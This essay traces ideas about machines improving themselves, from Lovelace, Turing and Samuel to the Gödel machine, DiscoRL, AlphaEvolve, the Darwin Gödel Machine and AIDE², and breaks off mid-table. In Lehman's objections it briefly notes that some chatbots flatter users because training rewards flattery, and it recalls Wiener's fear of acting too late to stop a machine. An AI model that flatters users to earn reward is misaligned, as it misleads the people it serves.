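The idea that a machine can only give back what its designer put in is much older than Go programs. Ada Lovelace gave its classic statement in *Notes by the Translator*, published in 1843 with her translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. In Note G, reprinted in *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

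Turing replied, as the physicist Douglas Hartree had, that Lovelace was describing the machines she knew about, and that this did not rule out machines that learn. He added that machines often surprised him, and suggested that people who think this impossible assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He also thought a machine could be "its own subject matter" by helping to write its own programs, predicting the effects of changes to its structure, and modifying its programs after observing the results of its own behaviour. In 1950, he considered these "possibilities of the near future".

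Turing, however, did not count all learning as genuine. In a passage quoted in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), he said that one could arrange a machine's experiences so that they automatically gave it a structure planned beforehand. He called this "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. By this standard, AlphaGo Zero's learning of Go was genuine, because nobody had planned the new corner sequences it came to prefer. The standard is also useful for judging automated design. If engineers set up the options so that only the design they already have in mind can win, the software that "finds" it has contributed very little.

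Ten years later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the computer scientist Arthur Samuel had much the same argument about a real program, Samuel's checkers player. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better than the person who had programmed it. He gave it the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but did not tell it how much each feature mattered, or even whether the feature was good or bad.

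Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, cited checkers programs like Samuel's as evidence that machines "transcend some of the limitations of their designers". The simplest game-playing machines give each feature a fixed weight, but these programs adjust the weights by studying past games. Wiener conceded that the list of features was still fixed, but he saw no definite limit to how far the approach could go and thought later machines could work at higher levels. He expected people to remain better at some level for a long time, although that level might keep rising.

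Samuel replied in *Science* that September. His central claim, quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, was that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions a machine seemed to have were the programmer's, or followed from them by rules the programmer had specified.

Samuel still expected machines to design more powerful machines, according to *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article in *Fortune* (Burck, 1964). He also expected programs that would modify their own rules, and programs that would modify the way they modified their rules. But he thought people would first have to show them how. He inferred that people would have to understand even more than before and would therefore stay on top.

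Whether Samuel was right depends on what "put in" means. If it covers everything that follows from the instructions, his claim is true of every program, even one that designs a better successor without help, so it can't be used to predict what machines will be able to do. If it covers only what the programmer knew, his own program is a counterexample, because he did not know the right weights. His prediction that people would stay in control needs a separate argument, because someone can start a process without understanding everything it produces. Wiener worried that people might understand a machine's actions only after it was too late to stop them. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified", which was reasonable for the computers of the time.

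Sandberg's remark about AlphaGo describes the present much as Samuel's position does. Unlike Samuel, Sandberg left open the possibility that software would one day supply the insight itself.

### The Gödel machine

I. J. Good (1962) imagined teaching a machine "its own construction" and asking it to design a better one. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) works out in mathematical detail how a program might redesign itself. The program can rewrite any of its software, including the part that looks for improvements, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

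The program starts with an ordinary problem-solving method and a proof searcher. People also give it axioms, which are formal statements describing its hardware, its initial code, what they assume about its environment, and its goal. The goal is a utility function, typically the total reward that the program can expect over the rest of its life:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at the present step, T is the last step, and E is the expected value. The searcher looks for a new piece of code together with a proof that

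u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep the old code and go on searching)

When it finds such a proof, the program runs the new code.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected reward from continuing to search. This includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so a small improvement does not qualify if waiting would be worth more. A rewrite that damaged the program's ability to make later improvements would also lower its expected reward, and the proof has to account for that. Schmidhuber can therefore show that each rewrite is the best available choice, given the axioms and the utility function. AlphaGo Zero's training had no comparable way to value a change by its effect on later learning.

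In practice, the problem is finding the proofs. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries out short programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with its length. Suppose the right program has 20 instructions, each chosen from a set of ten. Its share is one part in 10²⁰, so finding it could take about 10²⁰ times as long as running it. Even if the program ran in a millionth of a second, the search would take roughly three million years. The machine can improve its searcher, but it must first find a proof for that change too.

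Many useful changes may also be impossible to prove useful. Kurt Gödel, after whom Schmidhuber named the machine, showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, including those whose proofs would take too much time or memory. He argues that this should not worry us, because people "cannot do much either" when no proof exists.

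AlphaGo Zero is a good reason to doubt that. DeepMind had no proof that residual networks would learn Go better than plain ones. Its researchers tried them, and the program became over 600 Elo points stronger. A proof might be feasible for a simpler change, such as one of Schmidhuber's examples, making part of the proof searcher run twice as fast. Designers usually rely on experiments to judge a new learning rule or architecture. Using experiments makes self-design more practical but loses the guarantee a proof would give, since a change that does well in a test may still do harm elsewhere.

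### A checklist for self-design

These cases suggest questions to ask about any system that appears to improve itself. Turing's experimenter and Schmidhuber's axioms show why it matters who sets the goal, the search space (the designs the system can consider) and the evaluator (the test for which changes to keep). Lovelace, Samuel and Sandberg were mainly concerned with who proposes the change. The Gödel machine also raises the question of whether the change modifies the system that proposed it.

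The last question is whether each improvement makes the next round of improvement go better. Turing compared most minds to a pile of nuclear fuel below critical size, because an idea put into them produces on average less than one further idea. In a "supercritical" mind, one idea can grow into a whole theory. Similarly, if each improvement leads on average to half of another, one initial improvement yields two in total, counting itself. If it leads to 0.9 of another, the total is ten. At one or more, the total has no limit in this simple model. A long series of improvements can therefore still die out. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, warn that "repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive improvement".

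| Question | Tuning of AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero's training | Gödel machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal, the search space and the evaluator? | Engineers | Researchers | People set the goal and axioms; the code can rewrite almost any software |
| Who or what proposes changes? | The optimiser | The training software | The proof searcher |
| Does the change enter the system that proposed it? | No, it enters AlphaGo | No, it enters the network | Yes |
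| Does the next round improve as a result? | AlphaGo's training games improve; the optimiser does not | The training examples improve; the learning rule does not | It can, if the machine finds the proofs |

When engineers tuned AlphaGo, they set a higher win rate as the goal, chose which settings the optimiser could change, and decided to test the results in games against another version. The optimiser proposed the values, so software already deserves some credit for proposing improvements, though only within settings that people had created.

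The good settings went into AlphaGo, not the optimiser, though they helped later rounds by improving AlphaGo's training games. The optimiser also made better guesses as results came in, but its method for turning results into guesses stayed the same. It learned within a fixed design, much as AlphaGo Zero did.

The answer would change if "the system" meant AlphaGo, the optimiser and the engineers together. That system would have proposed changes to itself and adopted them, and the engineers did learn from the results. But by that standard, any successful laboratory redesigns itself. To credit the software, we have to define the system as the software alone and count the engineers' contributions as coming from outside.

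Even with that boundary, rising scores would not show that the software had become better at improving itself. A later round may gain more because it starts with a design that has more obvious faults. A fairer test would give the old and new improvers the same starting design and the same amount of computing, then compare how much each improves it. DeepMind had no reason to run such a test on AlphaGo's optimiser, since tuning AlphaGo did not produce a new optimiser.

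## Can a system learn a better learning rule than people have written?

In 2025, DeepMind published a learning rule, developed by software, that outperformed the best published human-written rules on a standard set of video games. The team included David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, and Satinder Singh, who wrote *Nature*'s commentary on AlphaGo Zero. The method, DiscoRL, is a form of meta-learning, in which an outer process improves the learning rule that an inner process uses. Unlike AlphaGo's optimiser, DiscoRL changes the learning rule itself, within limits that people chose.

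### Earlier searches

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one neural network, the controller, to design others layer by layer. Their system trained each new network to recognise objects in small photographs, tested it on other photographs, and used its accuracy as the controller's reward. For each layer, the controller chose one of four filter heights, one of four widths and one of four numbers of filters. With 64 options per layer, there are about 10²⁷ possible networks of 15 layers, even before counting the ways to connect the layers. The system trained 12,800 networks, all with a learning rule that people had written. This took two weeks on 800 GPUs, according to a survey of the field, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023). The best network misclassified 3.65 per cent of the test images, compared with 3.74 per cent for a similar human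 design and 3.46 per cent for the best human design in the comparison.

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) let software write the learning rule as well. Each candidate was a short program with one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn. The instructions were 65 high-school-level mathematical operations, with no derivatives or anything specific to machine learning. The search began with empty programs. In each cycle it typically picked ten programs at random, copied the best of them, usually made a random change to the copy, and discarded the oldest program in the population. Perhaps one program in 10¹² was good even for a trivial task, so the team built a system that could test up to 10,000 programs a second on each processor core.

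This process produced small neural networks trained by backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each weight contributed to an error. But other neural networks had labelled the data in that experiment, so a neural network was the natural answer, which is a little close to what Turing called cheating. In later experiments with real images, the search also found techniques that researchers already knew, such as averaging the weights over time.

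*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), introduced Learned Policy Gradient, a reinforcement learning rule that was itself a neural network. The researchers developed it on 15 tiny environments, mostly grids in which an agent collects objects, and then used it to train agents on Atari video games. These agents beat human players on 14 games, which was surprising given how simple the original environments were. Agents trained with A2C, a standard human-written rule, still did better overall. Three years later, Jackson, Jiang and colleagues still saw a gap in performance when researchers applied such learned rules to unfamiliar environments.

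Co-Reyes and Miao (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, wanted rules that people could read. Their team at Google wrote each rule's loss as a graph of simple operations and let evolution modify the graphs, which took about three days and 20,000 to 50,000 mutations. They seeded the search with human-designed rules such as DQN, the rule behind DeepMind's early Atari program. DQN estimates the future reward Q of each action, and trains by shrinking δ², the squared gap between that estimate and a target based on later experience. In the accompanying paper, also called *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021), the best rules from one such search had the form

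loss = δ² + k × Q

The extra term penalises high estimates, which counters DQN's tendency to overestimate. On the Atari game Road Runner, the new rule scored 65,516 against DQN's 39,544. When the search started from scratch, it rediscovered temporal-difference learning, which people developed in the 1980s and on which DQN is based.

In these years, searches that started from very little mostly found ideas people already had. The clearest improvement on a human-written rule came from a search that started with such a rule.

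### How DiscoRL works

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presented DiscoRL. AlphaGo Zero's learning rule moved its network's outputs towards targets that people had defined. DiscoRL's agents also move their outputs towards targets, but a second neural network, the meta-network, produces most of those targets. The meta-network's weights are the learning rule. They start out random, so at first the rule teaches agents nothing useful.

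An agent outputs a policy π, which is a probability for each possible action. It also estimates how much reward each action will bring and makes an auxiliary prediction about its policy. People defined all of these. The agent's remaining outputs, y and z, are lists of numbers to which nobody gave a meaning. The difference between them is that z depends on the action as well as the situation. A reader's summary of the research, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), simplifies the inner loss to

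loss = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux

The hats mark targets from the meta-network, and D measures how far an output is from its target. L_aux covers the reward estimates and the auxiliary prediction. (π and z had different meanings for AlphaGo Zero, where π was a target and z was the result of the game.) Training adjusts the agent's weights θ to reduce the loss.

The meta-network chooses the targets by working backwards through a short stretch of the agent's experience. It receives the agent's outputs, the rewards, and a signal if the game ended. It does not need the picture on the screen, so the same rule can train agents for games with different graphics and controls.

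The agent's predictions have no built-in meaning, but the meta-network can use them because it receives the agent's later predictions when it sets the targets for earlier moments. Suppose that one number in z tends to rise shortly before a large reward. The meta-network can then treat a rise as an early sign that the recent actions were good, and make them more likely before the reward arrives. Human-written rules do much the same with estimates of future reward, a technique called bootstrapping. The meta-network isn't programmed to bootstrap from y and z, but it develops the technique if doing so helps agents earn more reward.

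In Learned Policy Gradient, the initially meaningless numbers came to resemble estimates of future reward. DiscoRL's numbers go further, often spiking before big events such as large rewards and containing information about how unpredictable the agent's future choices will be. They also draw on different parts of the screen from those most important to the policy and the reward estimates. It seems fair to call this an invention, although people had designed the system to include numbers with no preset meaning.

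The outer process changes the weights of the meta-network, η, so that agents trained by it earn a higher expected reward J. It follows the meta-gradient:

∇_η J ≈ E[(∇_η θ)(∇_θ J)]

The first factor is how a change in the rule would change an agent's final weights, and the second is how a change in those weights would change its reward. E is the average over many agents, each playing its own game.

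A made-up case with one weight shows how the two factors combine. An agent's score is −(θ − 3)², so its best weight is 3. The agent starts at θ = 0, and the learning rule moves the weight to 6η. If η is 0.1, the weight becomes 0.6. From there, the score rises by 4.8 per unit of θ, and θ rises by 6 per unit of η, so the meta-gradient is 4.8 × 6 = 28.8 and the outer process increases η. If η is 0.6, the weight overshoots to 3.6, the meta-gradient is −7.2, and the outer process reduces η. With small enough steps, η settles at 0.5, which takes the agent to its best weight in a single update. DiscoRL adjusts all the meta-network's weights at once in this way, calculating the meta-gradient through a series of agent updates.

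This avoids much of the computation that made redesigning AlphaGo Zero by trial and error impractical. The meta-gradient gives an update for every weight in the rule after only a short window of training, so the rule can improve while the agents are still learning. The best rule for Atari emerged after about 600 million steps per game, or roughly three ordinary training runs.

Calculating the meta-gradient is computationally demanding, though, because the computer has to trace the rule's effect through every update in the window. In a straightforward implementation, the memory needed grows with the number of updates. In *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) reorganised the calculation and cut memory use by more than a factor of ten in some set-ups. They also point out that ordinary training is a special case of the same scheme, in which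 a person acts as the outer process by adjusting the settings by hand.

Short windows also have the drawback that short tests of AlphaGo Zero would have had: they can favour rules whose benefits come quickly.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar games

DeepMind's researchers developed a learning rule called Disco57 on 57 Atari games, then froze it and used it to train new agents from scratch. These agents scored 13.86, an interquartile mean of human-normalised scores. Human-normalised scores count random play as 0 and a human reference player as 1. The interquartile mean is the average after removing the lowest and highest quarters of the results. For example, if eight games gave scores of 0.5, 2, 8, 12, 14, 18, 60 and 900, the interquartile mean would be 13, while the ordinary mean would be about 127, almost entirely because of one game.

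The measure is sensible for Atari, where a few games allow enormous scores. But it leaves out the worst quarter of the results, so an agent could play several games badly and still score 13.86. According to the notes on the research, the score is higher than that of any earlier published human-designed rule. Codesota's *Disco57*, a page on a benchmark-tracking site, ranks it only fifth among 12 systems. Scores on such lists may not be comparable, though, because researchers average results differently and train for different lengths of time.

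A more serious reservation is that DeepMind developed the rule on the same 57 games. Although the agents were new, the rule itself could have become specialised to Atari. The results on other games are therefore better evidence that the rule works well in general. DeepMind also developed a second version, Disco103, on a wider range of games.

| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Developed on | Atari | Atari, ProcGen (games with randomly generated levels) and DMLab-30 (3D tasks) |
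| Agents learning in parallel | 128 | 206 |
| Computing | 1,024 TPUv3 cores for 64 hours | 2,048 TPUv3 cores for 60 hours |
| Atari | 13.86 | Similar |
| ProcGen | Better than published methods, without having trained on it | Better than Disco57 |
| Crafter (a survival game) | Competitive | Human level |
| NetHack (a dungeon game) | Equivalent to third place in a 2021 competition | Better than Disco57 |
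| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | Below Disco103 | Close to MuZero |

Neither rule had trained agents on Crafter, NetHack or Sokoban during its development. The NetHack result is impressive because DeepMind added no special rewards or subtasks for that game. The Sokoban result is also impressive because Sokoban is a game of planning, and MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, plans ahead with tree search.

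Oh and colleagues conclude that a larger and more varied set of environments produces a better rule. That is plausible, and Learned Policy Gradient also performed better on Atari games as its creators added more kinds of toy environment. But the comparison between Disco57 and Disco103 does not isolate the effect of variety. The Disco103 run used more agents and about 123,000 core-hours, compared with 66,000 for Disco57, so some of the gain may have come from the extra computing.

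### Tests by other researchers

DeepMind released Disco103, and others have since tried it under conditions very different from those it was developed in. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, compared it with DQN, first published more than a decade earlier, on six small tasks. DQN did better on two control problems and the Atari games Breakout and Space Invaders, while Disco103 did better on Qbert and Seaquest. The agents were small, trained for only 4 million decisions, and received the contents of the console's memory instead of the screen image. With five agents per task and widely varying scores, the results are weak evidence about which rule is better in general, but decent evidence that Disco103 does not beat older rules everywhere.

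Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, investigated how the Disco103 rule works. The rule has an internal memory that carries over between updates throughout an agent's training. In Catch, a simple game, Luo multiplied the rewards by factors from a thousandth to a thousand, and agents coped with the whole range. When Luo reset the memory after each update, they coped only with factors of one or more, so the memory evidently helps the rule deal with very small rewards.

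Luo also reversed the controls partway through training to see how quickly agents recovered. Disco103 led DQN by 0.516 on Luo's measure, but the two set-ups stored different amounts of past experience for the agents to keep learning from. When Luo gave DQN the same storage capacity, Disco103 fell slightly behind, by 0.090, so its earlier lead came from the difference in storage rather than from the learning rule.

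A similar problem arises when several agents learn together. Disco103 developed in single-agent games, which do not change in response to what the agent has learned. A partner that is also learning does. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested it with such partners in more than 1,800 runs, comparing it mainly with MAPPO, a human-written rule for teams. They separated an agent's own progress from its partner's by recombining trained and untrained versions of each. If J(F, P) is the team's score with agent F and partner P, and the subscripts 0 and T mean before and after training, then

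team gain = J(F_T, P_T) − J(F_0, P_0)

agent's own gain = J(F_T, P_0) − J(F_0, P_0)

In a short navigation task, teams with Disco103 gained 1.066, but the agent's own gain was −0.119, meaning that the trained agent did slightly worse than the untrained one when each was paired with the original partner. All the team's improvement came from the partner and from habits that worked only for that pair.

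Disco103 did better in other tests. With training eight times as long, it overtook MAPPO in navigation. In Overcooked, a game in which players share a cramped kitchen, MAPPO's agents scored 18.49 with the partners they had trained with but only 2.99 with unfamiliar ones, and often got in their way. Disco103's agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners. At least in this game, a rule developed without partners produced more adaptable teammates than one that people had designed for teamwork.

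### Lehman's objections

Joel Lehman, a researcher at Lila Sciences and the University of Oxford, wrote *Nature*'s commentary on DiscoRL. Lehman was impressed that the rule worked on unfamiliar tasks, but did not think AI was about to start improving itself without human guidance, and noted that DeepMind's researchers had not claimed this. In Lehman's view, their main conceptual advance was a new way for a network to express a learning rule. This defined the search space, which had to be broad enough to contain new rules but restricted and smooth enough for the outer process to find them. Radically different ideas about reinforcement learning lie outside that space, and including them would take new human insights.

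AlphaGo Zero's learning rule is a good example, because it takes its targets from a tree search. DiscoRL's meta-network receives only a record of the agent's actions, predictions and rewards. It cannot run a simulation, so no setting of its weights would reproduce AlphaGo Zero's rule. If DeepMind had built DiscoRL in 2015 and applied it to Go, the system might have found a better way to learn from finished games, but not Silver's idea.

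Lehman also doubted that the meta-gradient could keep producing innovations, because it improves a single rule in many small steps, while a community of researchers explores many different ideas at once. DiscoRL partly answers this doubt, since small steps led it to develop predictions that people had not specified. This does not show that the process could keep producing surprises indefinitely.

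Lehman's other main objection is that a video game has a score, but for many real tasks nobody knows how to write a reward that captures what people want. Some chatbots flatter their users, for example, because users rate flattery highly and training therefore encourages it. A better learning rule does not solve this problem and might make it worse, since an agent that learns more efficiently can also become better at earning a badly chosen reward.

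Part of Lehman's criticism is specific to this method, and others may do better. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on the same set of learned components, including a loss function and an optimiser. One approach trained a neural network as the rule, as DiscoRL does, using either meta-gradients or evolution. Others copied a trained rule into a second network or a readable formula, or had a language model propose rules as code. Copying a rule into another network sometimes improved it without further experience in the environments. Formulas worked poorly for rules with memory or many inputs. The language model found effective rules after few trials if it started from a good one. The paper also cites earlier work in which evolution often produced better rules than meta-gradients, so DeepMind's method was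 not obviously the best available.

The 2021 search, which began with DQN, showed a similar dependence on a good starting point. DiscoRL had no such starting point, since its meta-network began with random weights, but people chose the architecture, the inputs, the general form of the loss and the games.

Gaspard tried to automate the supply of games by using random neural networks to determine how each game responded to actions and what it rewarded. Gaspard screened for games in which learning helped, picked 16, and used DiscoRL's procedure to develop a new rule on them. The new rule beat its untrained version on all 26 test games, including six that people had designed, but DQN still did better on most of them. The run used 225 million steps of experience, less than a hundredth of what Disco57 needed, so a larger run might do better. Gaspard still designed the game generator and chose which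 games to keep.

### Who did what

The questions asked of AlphaGo Zero and the Gödel machine also apply to DiscoRL, whose goal, search space and evaluator all came from people. The goal was the reward in each game, and the evaluator was an estimate of how much reward agents earned under the current rule. Software made every change to the rule within the search space. It deserves a much larger share of the credit than AlphaGo's optimiser, which chose values for a few settings that engineers already understood. DeepMind's researchers had to study the finished rule to find out what its predictions were about, and they have only a partial answer.

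The changes to the meta-network affected how every later agent learned, but the process that calculated the meta-gradient stayed as people had written it. In AlphaGo Zero, too, one part of the system improved while the procedure for improving it stayed the same.

An obvious next step would be to use a discovered rule in the outer process, so that it helps train its own successor. The 2020 results are somewhat encouraging, because on most of its training environments Learned Policy Gradient beat A2C, a method from the same family as the outer process that produced the rule. But in those environments the rule was training agents to collect objects on a grid. Training a learning rule is a very different task with far slower feedback, and the rule may not be good at it.

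## Can language models invent improvements to AI systems, including themselves?

DiscoRL could change a learning rule only within a form that DeepMind's researchers had designed. A language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text, is less restricted because it can write code, and most of an AI system is code. If asked to improve a training program, it might suggest a new setting, a different learning rule or a tree search that nobody had listed as an option. It has also learned from much of the published research, so its suggestions are far better than random changes. AutoML-Zero had to test thousands of programs a second, while the two agent-rewriting systems described below tested no more than 100 new versions per run.

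These systems share a basic loop. People supply starting code and an evaluator. The language model reads the code, usually with the scores of earlier attempts, and writes a changed version. A computer runs that version and the evaluator scores it. The system saves good versions for the model to start from in later rounds. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the language model producing the variation and the evaluator selecting what survives.

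### Training code and learning rules

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025. It uses two versions of Gemini, a fast one to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce better ones. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), one of the pieces of code it improved was a kernel (a small, heavily used routine) for training Gemini itself. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones, which made the kernel 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

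So a system built on Gemini sped up Gemini's training, but the effect on later rounds of improvement must have been tiny. If the kernel ran at 1.23 times its old speed, it took 19 per cent less time. For that to save 1 per cent of total training time, the kernel must have accounted for about 5 per cent of it, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than 5 per cent. Suppose, generously, that a 1 per cent saving made the next version of AlphaEvolve 1 per cent better at finding savings. It would then find a saving of 1.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Each improvement would lead to only a hundredth of another, far less than the one full improvement needed to sustain the chain.

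AlphaEvolve's other gains in computing were also in efficiency. A scheduling rule it found recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also sped up one version of FlashAttention, a common routine in language models, by up to 32.5 per cent. Google DeepMind (2026) later reported that the payments company Klarna had used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Kernel work that had taken experts weeks took days of automated experiments.

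AlphaEvolve has also changed how AI systems learn. DeepMind gave it a bare outline of a program, and it designed much of a training procedure for discovering matrix multiplication algorithms. This took 15 successive changes, including new code for the optimiser, the loss function and the starting weights. AlphaGo's optimiser could not have made changes like these. AlphaEvolve's procedure found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than was possible using Volker Strassen's 1969 work. Researchers have since used AlphaEvolve to discover algorithms for multi-agent learning, in which several players learn at once.

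People still define the problem. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer has to provide instructions for the task, an initial program and an evaluator. How much work this takes varies a lot. DeepMind's team set up most of its experiments on more than 50 open mathematical problems within hours. But the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Many details of what they wanted became clear only after they saw its early results.

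A language model that proposes a good learning rule may be repeating one from a textbook. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this by banning the standard mechanisms. Candidate rules could not use bootstrapping, temporal-difference errors or the "actor-critic" design, in which one part chooses actions and another judges them. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, wrote rules as working code, rewrote parts of them and combined pairs of rules.

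The team used each candidate rule to train agents 25 times, five times on each of five simple tasks such as balancing a pole. One generation took about 30 hours on four GPUs, so a ten-generation search took 12 or 13 days. The search was practical only because the tasks were so small.

GPT-5.2 produced the two best rules, and the team tested them on ten tasks, including five not used in the search. On one of the new tasks, a simulated swimmer, one of these rules, CG-FPD, scored 248, while PPO and SAC, two standard rules written by people, scored 95 and 88. On a simulated walker, CG-FPD scored 1,604, well below PPO (3,163) and SAC (4,595). Of the other three new tasks, it tied with them on one, came between them on another and finished slightly behind on the third. These scores somewhat overstate performance, because they come from the best point in each training run and agents often got worse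 afterwards. The team had also tuned the new rules' hyperparameters after the search.

CG-FPD learns a model of its environment, uses the model to make short plans, and trains a network to imitate those plans. AlphaGo Zero likewise trained its network to imitate the results of looking ahead. So a language model that was forbidden to use the usual methods proposed an idea similar to the one behind AlphaGo Zero. DiscoRL's search space did not include this kind of idea.

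This is weaker evidence of invention than it seems, because GPT-5.2 had almost certainly learned from descriptions of AlphaGo Zero, and Sygkounas and colleagues say that their discoveries recombine existing mechanisms and are not fundamentally new. But AlphaGo Zero also mainly combined components that people had already published. If such combinations count as insights when people make them, it is hard to dismiss them when software does. A fairer objection is that CG-FPD was a much smaller advance than AlphaGo Zero.

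The best scores rose over the ten generations. The language model, the agent's network, the tasks and the evaluator stayed the same throughout, so the proposals could improve only by starting from a better stock of rules.

### An agent that edits its own code

A scaffold is the code, tools and instructions that turn a language model into an agent by letting it run commands, edit files and work through a task in many steps. The scaffold strongly affects how well the agent performs, and a coding agent can rewrite its own scaffold because it is ordinary code.

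*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models improve a coding agent built on a language model. It keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself, but tests each change instead of proving that it will help. The first agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, a second language model, OpenAI's o1, read the log of a task that an agent had failed and suggested one general improvement. The agent then made that change to its own code. The new agent attempted a set of programming tasks and joined an archive of agents if it could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

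The archive matters because a change that does harm at first can make a better one possible later. The system chose which agent to modify next with a probability proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is how many working descendants it had produced directly. An agent that solved 50 per cent of tasks and already had four such descendants would get a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solved 40 per cent and had none would get 0.27, so the system would be almost three times as likely to choose the weaker but less explored agent.

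Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks: SWE-bench (real problems from Python projects) and Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages). They also ran versions with parts of the system removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
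| Always modify the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keep only the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The best human-designed open-source agent solved 51 per cent of the same SWE-bench tasks. The Polyglot scores in the table come from a sample of 50 tasks. On the full benchmark, the gain was smaller, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

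Most of the changes were sensible, ordinary engineering. The agent learned to view selected lines of a file and to replace a piece of text instead of rewriting the whole file. It began to make several attempts at a task and have a language model pick the best. It also tried again if its solution had changed nothing except test files.

Tests on other models and benchmarks gave mixed results. The improved SWE-bench scaffold worked even better with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raising its score from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent. It also doubled the starting agent's score on Polyglot. But the scaffold developed on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini added only 1.3 points when run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues count these small gains as evidence that the improvements carry over between models. It seems more likely that many of the Polyglot changes made up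 for weaknesses of o3-mini that the other models did not share.

The third row of the table is the most relevant to self-improvement. In that version, the starting agent made every change, so the agents being modified could improve but the agent modifying them could not. Comparing it with the full system comes close to a fair test of whether newer agents are better at making improvements than the starting agent. The full system finished 11 points higher on SWE-bench and 10 points higher on Polyglot. On SWE-bench, 51 per cent of its new agents could still edit code, compared with 33 per cent when the starting agent made the changes.

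That is evidence that better agents made better changes, but it was not an equal comparison because the full system cost more than twice as much to run. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system three times on Polyglot, with consistent results, but did not repeat the comparison versions. Progress also did not speed up. Gains tapered off early with a fixed modifier, and self-modification mainly kept them going for longer.

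People kept everything outside the scaffold fixed, including the language models' weights, the benchmarks, the instructions to o1, and the rules for keeping and choosing agents. Zhang and colleagues hope later versions will rewrite the code that trains the language model, but they left this out because of the computing it would need.

### AIDE²: one agent rewrites another

Weco, a company that makes AI research agents, announced a more ambitious system, AIDE², on 14 July 2026, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026). The primary account is *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* by Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026). An inner agent tries to improve code for tasks such as training a model or solving a hard scheduling-style puzzle, and an outer agent rewrites the inner agent. The inner agent began as a stripped-down version of Weco's earlier software and used a cheap model, Gemini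 3 Flash. The outer agent was Weco's product, which people had developed over two years, and it ran on the stronger Claude Opus 4.7.

AIDE² keeps two sets of scores apart. While it works on a task, the inner agent sees only a public score. It then submits one solution, which the system tests on data that the agent has never seen. The agent's grade is the average of these private scores:

g(a) = (1/T) × Σ_t r_priv(x_t)

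Here a is the agent, T is the number of tasks, x_t is the solution the agent submitted for task t, and r_priv is the private score. The outer agent's rewrite is kept only if it has the highest grade so far. Every version gets the same dollar budget for each task, so no version can win by spending more.

In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by Weco's human-built agent. The kept rewrites came in rounds 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. After the first two, they were 8 to 22 rounds apart, with no sign of coming faster. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites.

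The highest of many noisy grades is usually partly due to luck. If 99 rewrites were all exactly as good as the original, and chance varied their grades with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best would still appear about 0.025 better. Weco therefore tested the agents from rounds 47 and 85 on four outside benchmarks that had no influence on the search.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Round 47 | Round 85 | Human-built agent |
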